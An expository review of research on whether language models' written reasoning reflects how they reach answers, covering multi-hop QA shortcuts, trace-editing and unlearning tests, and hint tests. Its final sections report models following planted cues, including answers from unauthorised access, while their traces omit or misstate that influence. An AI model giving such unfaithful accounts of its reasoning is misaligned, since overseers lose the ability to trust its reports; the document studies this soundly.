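One question asks where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. No distractor document mentions a headquarters, so a program can find the answer just by looking for that word. Jiang and Bansal copy the document about the company, replacing "Mumbai" with "Delhi" and the company's name with the title of an unrelated article. The text now includes a "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" with its headquarters in Delhi. A program that only looks for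 headquarters has to guess between the two cities, but a reader who knows that Warrier worked for Tata can ignore the fake company. To keep models from learning to recognise fakes by their odd titles, they also add a genuine document with the same title. They checked 50 examples and found none in which a fake document made the original answer wrong.

They tested a model like the one Yang and colleagues published with HotpotQA. With the usual distractors, 42.3% of its answers exactly matched the correct ones, but with the fake documents, 26.7% did. Of the answers that became wrong, 96.3% overlapped with a fake document. We would expect these mistakes from a model that matches words, but a model that tried to follow the chain and often failed might make them too.

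Training the model to mark supporting facts as well as answer made it more robust. With this training, its exact match fell by 9 points, from 43.1% to 34.0%, instead of by 16. Learning to show the path apparently pushed this model towards the intended reasoning. But the same training did not make a model that Jiang and Bansal designed to read the question in two stages more robust. That model lost 13 points without the training and 14 with it.

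### Both facts, no connection

A model can list the correct supporting facts by using a shortcut, even though the list must include a fact that a shortcut to the answer alone would skip. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. A model can find the first because no other sentence mentions the Cold War, and the second because no other sentence has a country gaining independence at a stated time. It can then mark both facts and answer "India" without using the shared year to connect them.

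This path matches the gold path, but the model never compared the two years. If the text had said that India gained independence in 1950, the model would have marked the same two sentences and given the same answer. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, because the model selects and uses each fact without reference to the other. Finding one fact in isolation is fine if the model then uses it to find the other.

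Their formal condition captures this by never letting the model see all the facts at once. Let *C* be the text and *F* its set of supporting facts. Split *F* into two parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂, so that each part contains at least one fact and no fact is in both. Then run the model twice on the same question:

- on *C* without *F*₂, where it marks the set of facts *G*₁ and gives the answer *a*₁
- on *C* without *F*₁, where it marks the set of facts *G*₂ and gives the answer *a*₂

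The model meets the condition for supporting facts if there is a split for which

G₁ ∪ G₂ = F

and for answers if, for some split, whichever of *a*₁ and *a*₂ it gave with the higher confidence score is correct. Pooling two lists or picking the higher score involves no reasoning about how the facts fit together, so any success must come from handling the two parts separately. Two facts allow only one split. In general, *n* facts allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, which makes three splits for three facts and seven for four, and success on any of them counts.

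For the Watts question, the first run would include the sentence about Erik but not the one about William F. Watts, and the second run would do the reverse. The birth-date shortcut works in the second run. If the model's confidence in its answer is lower in the first run, the combined answer is 5 May 1939, and the model meets the condition.

### How much of the score comes from combining facts

Trivedi and colleagues applied this test to XLNet, a 2019 language model that they had trained on HotpotQA. For each question, they ran the model with each of the two gold paragraphs removed in turn and combined the outputs. They then compared the score from these partial texts with the score from the full text, and counted the lower one as the part the model could get by disconnected reasoning. For example, if a model scores 1.0 with the full text and 0.6 with the partial texts, 0.6 counts as disconnected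 reasoning and the remaining 0.4 as the result of combining facts.

By this measure, only 17.5 points of XLNet's 71.9 answer F1 came from combining facts. It could get the other three quarters without ever being given both paragraphs together. The much simpler model from the original HotpotQA paper got roughly as many points from combining facts, so most of the apparent progress between the two was in disconnected reasoning. On the joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the simpler model by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts.

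To see how well disconnected reasoning could do on this dataset, they also trained XLNet on the partial texts. It then identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the gold sentences with an F1 of 75.7. A high score for supporting facts on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a system connected those facts.

To check the method, Trivedi and colleagues tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't combine information across paragraphs. Its scores on the full and partial texts were nearly identical, as they should be. They also checked whether distractors sometimes supplied the missing fact, which would make a partial text sufficient, and found this for only 2 of 115 questions.

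The 17.5 is still an estimate. It assumes that a model that can answer from partial texts answers the same way when it has the full text. But a model might connect the facts when both are present and guess when one is missing. The result also depends on the metric. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) reports that its XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs from partial texts with an F1 of 75.0 but an exact match of only 14.5%. A model that is used to marking two paragraphs will probably mark a wrong one when only one gold paragraph is there, which lowers F1 only partly but counts as a complete miss under exact match. The finding is more robust for answers, where exact match was 62.0% with the full text and 38.0% with the partial texts.

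A more serious problem is that a model may have learned the missing fact elsewhere. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises such a model. If it has learned that the Cold War began in 1947, it can correctly connect that year with India's independence even when the text omits the first date. This matters more for current language models, whose training data includes many copies of Wikipedia's content, than it did for the small models of 2020. A current model might recall Bill Watts's birthday without using the passage, and then mark the two sentences that fit. The test would wrongly count this recall as disconnected reasoning.

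### When the model writes out its path

In the systems above, the same network produces the answer and the supporting facts side by side. PATH-FID, a system from 2022, instead writes the title of a passage and the numbers of its relevant sentences, does the same for the next passage, and then writes the answer. Because the path comes first, as in a reasoning trace, we might hope that the answer follows from it.

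In *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023) found that a path matching the human one often doesn't show that the model reasoned that way. One question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964. The gold path goes from the article on Bigfoot to the one on the Dewey Lake Monster, also known as the Michigan Bigfoot. The model PATH-FID started its path from Chessie, a sea monster with no connection to that lake, and still gave the correct answer.

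Their own system, SeqGraph, adds a map of how the passages are linked. When a passage mentions the subject of another passage, SeqGraph draws an arrow from the mention to that passage's title. A second network processes these arrows and adds the result to the language model's representation of the text. The table compares the larger versions of three systems on HotpotQA. Partial texts have one gold paragraph removed, so a lower score in the last column is better.

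| System | Answer F1, full text | Answer F1, partial texts |
|---|---|---|
| FiD (writes only the answer) | 79.4 | 53.5 |
| PATH-FID (writes path, then answer) | 79.0 | 48.8 |
| SeqGraph (path, answer and links) | 81.6 | 45.7 |

Writing the path lowered the partial-text score by about five points, and the links lowered it by another three. That is progress, but SeqGraph could still get more than half of its score without seeing both gold paragraphs together. For the smaller versions, the links changed the partial-text score by less than one point.

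On the folklore question, SeqGraph wrote the gold path exactly, with the right titles and sentences, but then wrongly answered "Bigfoot". Ramesh and colleagues present this as a success because the path is connected, and in that respect it is better than PATH-FID's. But the example also shows that a model can reproduce the full human path and still fail to draw the right conclusion.

Changing the training instead of the architecture has also had uneven results. Guo and colleagues train a model to separate what it can predict from one paragraph, what it can predict from the remaining paragraphs, and what it can predict only from all of them together. This lowered BERT's joint score on partial texts from 32.5 to 26.7 and barely changed its score on full texts. XLNet's partial-text score fell by only one point, and DFGN's rose slightly.

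### Asking about the steps separately

Another way to test the inference is to ask the model about each step separately. If a model answers the Watts question correctly but can't identify Erik Watts's father from the same text, it probably didn't find the date by first identifying the father. Passing the test is less informative, because a model that can answer "Who is Erik's father?" and "When was Bill Watts born?" is able to take the intended route but may have taken the shortcut anyway.

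Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, tested a different kind of step, the reasons for accepting one answer and rejecting the others. They took 943 multiple-choice questions from ReClor, a dataset based on graduate admission exams. Crowd workers wrote a reason why each choice was right or wrong, and the researchers turned these reasons into 3,003 subquestions. In one passage, Trisha wants families to return to traditional values, and Jerod thinks they are good enough as they are. The main question asks what the two disagree about, and the answer is whether the family is adequate as it is. One wrong choice is whether the family is no longer traditional, and the subquestion asks why that choice is wrong. The answer is that the two agree on this.

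The best model on the main questions was LLaMA 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It answered 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 91.5% for people. The next table covers only the main questions that the model, or the people, got right:

| | LLaMA 2 70B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestions on why the right choice is right (%) | 90.7 | 92.8 |
| Subquestions on why a wrong choice is wrong (%) | 50.5 | 79.3 |
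| Main questions with every subquestion correct (%) | 21.8 | 57.8 |

The model could justify the correct choice almost as well as people could, but often failed to identify what was wrong with the others. The wording may have caused this, because many subquestions about wrong choices contain awkward negations. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore dropped the subquestions and had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, match each choice directly to one of four reasons. It succeeded for 89.7% of the right choices and 31.5% of the wrong ones, when guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the main questions fell from 72.2% to 66.0% when it was given the human reasons against the wrong choices. InstructGPT apparently didn't pick answers by ruling out the alternatives as a careful reader would.

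People also failed at least one subquestion for more than 40% of the main questions they got right, so a failed subquestion doesn't prove that someone answered by luck. The models are also old. The results are good evidence that a right answer in 2023 did not guarantee an understanding of the reasons, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with the reasoning models of 2026.

### Closing the known shortcuts

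Choosing better distractors only partly fixes the problem. Min and colleagues collected 50 candidate paragraphs for each question and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model considered most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining it on questions with such distractors raised the score to 60.1, even though it still could not combine paragraphs. Distractors about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as other people or other places, lowered the score to 40.7, and retraining raised it to 58.4.

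Making the model search all of Wikipedia looks more promising, because Wikipedia covers many animals and the bonobo no longer stands out. The single-paragraph model scored only 38.4 in this setting, but much of the difficulty was in the search, which often failed to retrieve the gold paragraphs. When Min and colleagues added the gold paragraphs to 500 retrieved ones, the score rose to 53.1.

Trivedi and colleagues changed the task instead. They pair each question with three different texts. Two of the texts are each missing one of the two supporting facts. The third has both facts but is missing a random distractor, so length doesn't reveal which text is sufficient. The model must classify each text as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. Its answer counts only if all three classifications are correct, and otherwise it scores zero.

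In the Cold War example, a disconnected model wrongly treats the text as sufficient when the sentence about the Cold War is missing. It takes the next best match, a sentence about a war that started in 1950, and puts it beside India's independence in 1947. A model that compared the years would detect the mismatch. Adding the sufficiency test reduced the answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. The test also worked better than fake documents of the kind that Jiang and Bansal use. On the joint score for answers and supporting sentences, XLNet could reach 47 with the fake documents, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

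Dataset builders can also limit shortcuts from the start. HotpotQA's workers wrote whole questions that were meant to require both paragraphs. For MuSiQue, a 2022 dataset, Ramesh and colleagues report that the builders combined single-hop questions from several existing datasets into questions with two to four hops, then filtered the results strictly. Each question comes with its decomposition and intermediate answers, so a scorer can check the intermediate steps of any system that reports them. SeqGraph's answer F1 was 56.9 on MuSiQue, compared with 81.6 on HotpotQA. Writing out the path raised exact match from 36.0% to 42.3% on MuSiQue but made no real difference on HotpotQA, perhaps because a model gains little from writing steps it doesn't need.

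Lower scores don't prove that a dataset requires the intended reasoning, though researchers sometimes treat them as proof. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on the paper's new dataset than on HotpotQA, and concludes that many of the new questions require multi-hop reasoning. They may, but they could also just be harder for a single-hop model to answer with the same shortcuts.

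Each of these repairs targets a shortcut that someone had already noticed. Even under the sufficiency test, a model can still score 40.7 points by checking separately whether the text mentions the Cold War and whether it mentions a country's independence. No arrangement of distractors will stop a language model from remembering the answer. Even if only the intended reasoning worked on a dataset, success would show that the model had connected the facts somewhere, but not that it did so in the steps it printed.

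## How can one test whether the answer depends on the path?

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against having people read a model's steps and judge whether they look like its real reasoning. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so readers' ratings only measure plausibility. Comparing the path with a gold explanation has the same problem, because gold explanations reflect what people think a model should do. Gold explanations also don't help with wrong answers, which come from a process just as right ones do.

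Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and proving this for one method after another achieves little. They would rather know for which models, tasks or kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

Most tests change the text the model reads, the reasoning path it writes, or the model itself, and then measure how much the answer changes.

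### Changing the text

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human highlights, including MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI, and proposed two measures of whether a model's own highlights are faithful. Let *x* be the text, *r* the part that the model cites, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads *x*. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

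sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model gives the answer 5 May 1939 a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.40 without the two cited sentences about the Watts family, and 0.85 with those two sentences alone. Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the answer depended heavily on the cited sentences. Its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that removing the rest of the text barely changed the probability.

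A model using the birth-date shortcut could produce exactly these numbers, since the cited sentences include the date. Removing the cited sentences one at a time, as in the test by Trivedi and colleagues, would reveal more. The measures show which parts of the text matter to the answer, but learning how the model combines them requires choosing which parts to remove with a particular shortcut in mind.

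As a baseline, DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly chosen words. On MultiRC, highlights based on attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.036, barely above the 0.029 for random words. Highlights from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's answers on many altered inputs, scored 0.213. Yet the attention highlights agreed better with the human ones than LIME's did (0.244 against 0.208, where 1 is perfect). LIME may have an advantage in the comprehensiveness test because the test also alters the input.

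The main flaw is that a text with parts removed is unlike the model's training texts. The model's confidence might drop from 0.90 to 0.40 because the text is unusual, not because the evidence is missing. One remedy is to retrain the model on cut texts. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method that does this, but they reuse the existing model. Retraining creates other problems. The new model may learn to answer from whatever remains, and its scores describe a different model from the one that gave the explanation. Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. If the passage gave the birth date twice and the model cited only the sentence it had used, removing that sentence might change nothing.

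### Changing the path

A reasoning trace is part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so researchers can edit it directly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

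Lanham and colleagues first cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stays the same wherever they cut, it was presumably fixed before the model wrote its reasons. They call this post-hoc reasoning.

Next, they had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and let the assistant continue the trace from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The assistant correctly worked out that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. When the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

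The first two columns of numbers below show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Task | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
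| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

An answer can depend on a reasoning trace that does not make it more accurate. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

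The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so its two answers could differ on at most about 8% of the questions, however closely it followed its own reasoning. The same limit affects the results on model size, which compare each model's answers with the full trace and with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as the models grew and as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. A safer conclusion is that larger models needed the trace less. A model that can do a calculation without writing it down could still describe it correctly in its trace. Lanham and colleagues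 themselves say that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful.

Researchers ran two more tests for hidden uses of the trace. To see whether its wording contained a code, they had a model paraphrase the trace without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, so the benefit apparently came from the content. To see whether the model just needed more computation before answering, they replaced the trace with rows of dots, which gave no gain. Accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, perhaps because rows of dots, like truncated traces, are unlike the training data.

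If a model gives the same answer after someone plants a mistake in its trace, the test doesn't show whether the model used the trace. Suppose someone changes the year in a trace about Bill Watts to 1949 and the model still answers 1939. It may have ignored the trace, or it may have compared the trace with the passage and corrected the year. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plants errors such as "3+4=6" in the traces of reasoning models to see whether they recover, and describes "hidden self-correction".

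*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 a wrong first step as if they had written it themselves. For most of them, accuracy fell by between 3.7% and 11.4%, and they wrote more than when they started from the question alone, apparently to recover from the mistake. A test that only looks for changed answers would count these recoveries as evidence that the trace didn't affect the model, when they show that it did. The paper mainly tested open models because the interfaces of closed ones generally don't let outsiders put text inside the trace.

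A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may be reacting to how the edited step is worded rather than to what it says. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered single steps of correct traces in seven ways and let the models continue. Changes of style, as well as errors of content, could make it harder for the models to recover. To avoid putting an unnatural sentence into the trace, *LIFT* (2025) supplements its edits with truncation, but this is less precise because it also removes all the later steps.

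A single score for a long trace also hides differences between its steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) mentions a study in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after about 70–85% of the trace. It also mentions a study that compared 100 continuations per sentence and identified planning and backtracking sentences as especially important.

### Changing the model

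A model may still recall a fact after researchers delete it from the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to delete the fact from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In their terms, this measures parametric faithfulness, while editing the text of the trace measures contextual faithfulness.

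In one test, researchers have the model write a trace and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely, while keeping the copy's output on other reasoning steps close to the original model's. They adjust only one set of layers, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. Then they ask each copy the original question without a trace. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, the trace counts as faithful.

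This test only works if the training removes the intended knowledge and little else. The training lowered the probability of the target sentence by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. Between 95% and 99.5% of the answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with roughly three to eight billion parameters on four datasets. Unlearning changed between 22% and 71% of the answers, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it changed more answers than planting a mistake in the trace did. The gap was large in one of the exceptions, Microsoft's Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% of the answers and planted mistakes changed 50%.

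They regard their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way. For example, someone who forgets when the laptop was invented can still work out that no one in ancient Greece used one, because there was no electricity.

Collateral damage, by contrast, raises the figure. Suppose that unlearning any one sentence changes 3% of answers by accident. A trace with five sentences then has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of passing the test by accident, if the accidents are independent, and a longer trace has a higher chance. This can't explain a rate of 71%, but it could account for a good part of a rate of 22%. Tutek and colleagues also report that stronger unlearning goes with more changed answers, with a correlation of 0.935, and take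 this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. We would also expect this correlation if heavier training simply did more damage, though the controls limit how much damage it could have done.

A better check used the traces that the models wrote after unlearning. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, judged that between 67% and 94% of these supported a different answer from the original trace. Unlearning had evidently changed the models' written reasoning as well as the letter they chose.

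They also had people rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned the step. Readers looking for the steps that most affected the model's answer would often have picked the wrong ones, as we would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

The test suits questions that a model answers from memory, which are the kind Tutek and colleagues used. It would be less useful for the Watts question, because a model that had unlearned Bill Watts's birthday could still get it from the passage. Arithmetic is also difficult to test this way, since a model that unlearns a step containing "7" and "+" may lose the ability to add in general.

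### Whether the tests agree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran two of these tests, unlearning and replacing the trace with dots, on traces that a third test, based on planted hints, had classed as unfaithful. Unlearning reversed that verdict, classing the trace as faithful, for at least half of the traces it could assess from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. Replacing the trace with dots also reversed many verdicts, up to 60% in one setting. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the dots reversed more verdicts and unlearning reversed fewer.

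Some of this disagreement comes from how the tests are defined. In the test with dots, a trace passes if the model's answer changes without it. The unlearning test uses only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, since otherwise it wouldn't be reasonable to assume that the model reasons the same way in both cases. It therefore excludes nearly all the traces that would pass the test with dots. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, because the test with dots detects answers that the model couldn't reach without writing, while the unlearning test measures whether the model's unwritten reasoning uses the same knowledge as its written reasoning.

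Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared measures by training models to score well on them. Their method, FaithMATE, samples several traces per question, scores them with one measure, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace. They then checked whether scores on the other measures also rose. They used three models with four to eight billion parameters and took questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Each case in the table is one combination of model, training method, dataset and pair of measures.

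| Measure used in training | Measure used in testing | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Unlearning, on both datasets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Contextual, on OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Contextual, on LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| One way of altering the trace | Another way, on OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One way of altering the trace | Another way, on LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

Gains transferred more reliably between unlearning and the contextual measures than among the contextual measures themselves. The other measures showed a gain in 45 of 72 cases, which is not far above the number expected if training affected them at random, about half. The gains were also small, averaging 0.013 for one training method and 0.020 for the other, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1.

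The amount that transferred depended on the measure. On OpenBookQA, training on the test with dots raised the unlearning score about 83% as much as training directly on unlearning did. Training on planted mistakes raised it only about a fifth as much. In 8 of 12 cases, training on planted mistakes made models worse on the paraphrase test. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model passes the test of planted mistakes by changing its answer when the trace changes, but passes the paraphrase test by keeping its answer when only the wording changes. Training that makes a model more sensitive to every edit would help with the first and hurt with the second.

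In one of the paper's examples of a higher score, a model is asked how to improve one's health, and the correct choice is a spa trip. Before training, the model chose the spa trip but wrote that its main benefit "is often aesthetic services or stress reduction", which might not improve general health. After training, it linked the choice to the supplied fact that rest is good for health. Its reasons now support its answer, which helps readers, but the example doesn't show whether the model's way of choosing also changed. The traces that improved most on the unlearning test were mostly different from those that improved most on the contextual tests, so the two kinds of test may measure different things even though their average scores tend to rise together.

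*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares measures in another way, by checking whether they reproduce a ranking of models based on labels of what the traces state. One measure tests whether the trace is necessary by blocking the model's attention to parts of its context. The paper finds this measure biased and unreliable on its own, and relies mainly on gradients, which measure how much the answer responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the text. But whether a trace mentions an influence is only indirect evidence of how the model reasoned, so this check compares one indirect measure with another.

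### Measuring without a known answer

These tests can't be checked against a known case, because nobody has a language model whose ordinary reasoning is known independently. Lanham and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their work. Without such knowledge, they can't say how much weight each test deserves, or whether there are kinds of unfaithfulness that none of their tests would find. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) likewise describes existing measures as proxies. Even perfect agreement among them wouldn't show that they are correct, because two tests that both remove text from the trace may share the same error.

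Researchers can partly test this by planting a known piece of reasoning in a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create two versions of a model, one with the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France and the other with the false belief that London is. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, even though both give the same answer and a reader would find the Berlin and London explanations equally absurd.

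A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava count how often it does:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

They tested seven measures, including the four ways of altering a trace that Lanham and colleagues used, on fact-checking, analogies, counting and questions adapted from StrategyQA. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Measures with graded scores did better than those with only two verdicts, probably in part because a measure gets no credit for a pair of explanations if it gives both the same verdict.

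This is a serious result for tests that researchers use to rank models, but Zaman and Srivastava can't be sure that the model used the reasoning they planted. In the main experiments, they planted a belief by stating it in the prompt, and they supplied matching explanations instead of using the model's own. They have to assume that the model answers no because of the planted belief. They also know only which fact the model should use, not the steps by which it uses it. The result leaves open how well unlearning would do, because it was not one of the seven measures tested.

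A stricter version would train a whole procedure into a model. For the Watts question, one could train one model to return any birth date in the passage and another to find the father first, then have both print the same two supporting sentences. A useful test would fail the first model and pass the second. Repeating this with many questions would show how often the test is wrong. Those error rates would apply to models trained to follow one simple procedure, but a large language model may use several routes to the same answer at once. A test that reliably catches a deliberately trained shortcut could still miss one that developed in ordinary training.

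## Do models state the things that swayed their answers?

An answer can depend on every step of a trace and still be swayed by something the trace leaves out. Suppose a user adds to a question that a professor favours choice C, and the model writes four sentences arguing for C, none of which mention the professor, and then answers C. Changing those sentences might well change the answer. But if the model would have argued for B without the user's remark, a reader can't tell that from the four sentences.

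The hint test looks for such omissions. Researchers plant a cue themselves, so they know of at least one influence on the answer, whatever else goes on inside the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs the test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a cue that points to a wrong choice, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
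3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the one the cue points to.
4. Decide whether the second trace acknowledges the cue.

The result is a share of the kept cases:

acknowledgement rate = (kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue) / (all kept cases)

If a cue changes 100 of 500 answers and the model acknowledges the cue in the traces for 30 of them, the rate is 30%. The other 400 cases don't count, including any in which the model mentions the professor and rejects the advice. A model that followed only two cues out of 500 and mentioned neither would score 0%, so the rate does not show how easily a model is misled. Most papers call this rate "faithfulness", but it covers only one known influence, and a trace that names the professor could be wrong about everything else.

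### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks that were hard for the models of the time. In one version, the user suggested an answer but said they were "curious to hear what you think". In another, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

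One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Claude 1.0 normally wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered "plausible". When the worked examples all had the answer A, which here stood for "implausible", it wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and that "eighteen" probably refers to American football or golf. Someone who knew little about soccer could accept either trace, and would see the problem only by comparing the two.

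The models may have left out the cue because they were copying the worked examples, whose explanations never mentioned one. Turpin and colleagues therefore also tested the suggested-answer cue without worked examples. They had expected omissions anyway, because nothing in training specifically rewards a model for reporting why it gave an answer, and the human explanations it learns from often leave out causes too.

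Reasoning models write much longer traces, which gives them more room to mention a cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six types of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that named it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

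### Twelve open models, two ways of judging

In 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. Five types of cue changed 10,276 answers in total, and a sixth type, which rarely worked, was left out of the count. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces. In a second method, a program searched the traces for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models voted on the traces where it found none.

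| Model | Developer | Acknowledged, Claude judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3 | 98.9 |
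| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Nvidia | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7 | 37.1 |

The size of a model explained almost none of the variation. The type of cue mattered a great deal:

| Cue | Changed answers | Claude judge (%) | Keywords and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
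| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The letter that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the argument depended on the opinion. A trace that mentions the opinion, says the model will work the problem out independently, and then reaches the professor's answer would pass the keyword search but might fail the judge's check. So most of these traces probably mentioned the professor, but it is unclear how many acknowledged how much the opinion influenced the answer.

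DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost twice the 39% from the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. How often DeepSeek-R1 discloses what influenced it depends on the cue and the judge, so neither figure is a general rate.

The test also assumes that the cue caused the change. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the cue changed it. Young ran each prompt once, on settings meant to limit this variation. The risk of counting unrelated changes is greatest for cues that rarely change answers. With the reminder of an earlier answer, 650 of 5,976 answers (11%) changed. If 3% of all the answers would have moved to that choice anyway (an invented figure), the reminder did not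 cause more than a quarter of the 650 changes, and those traces had no influence to mention.

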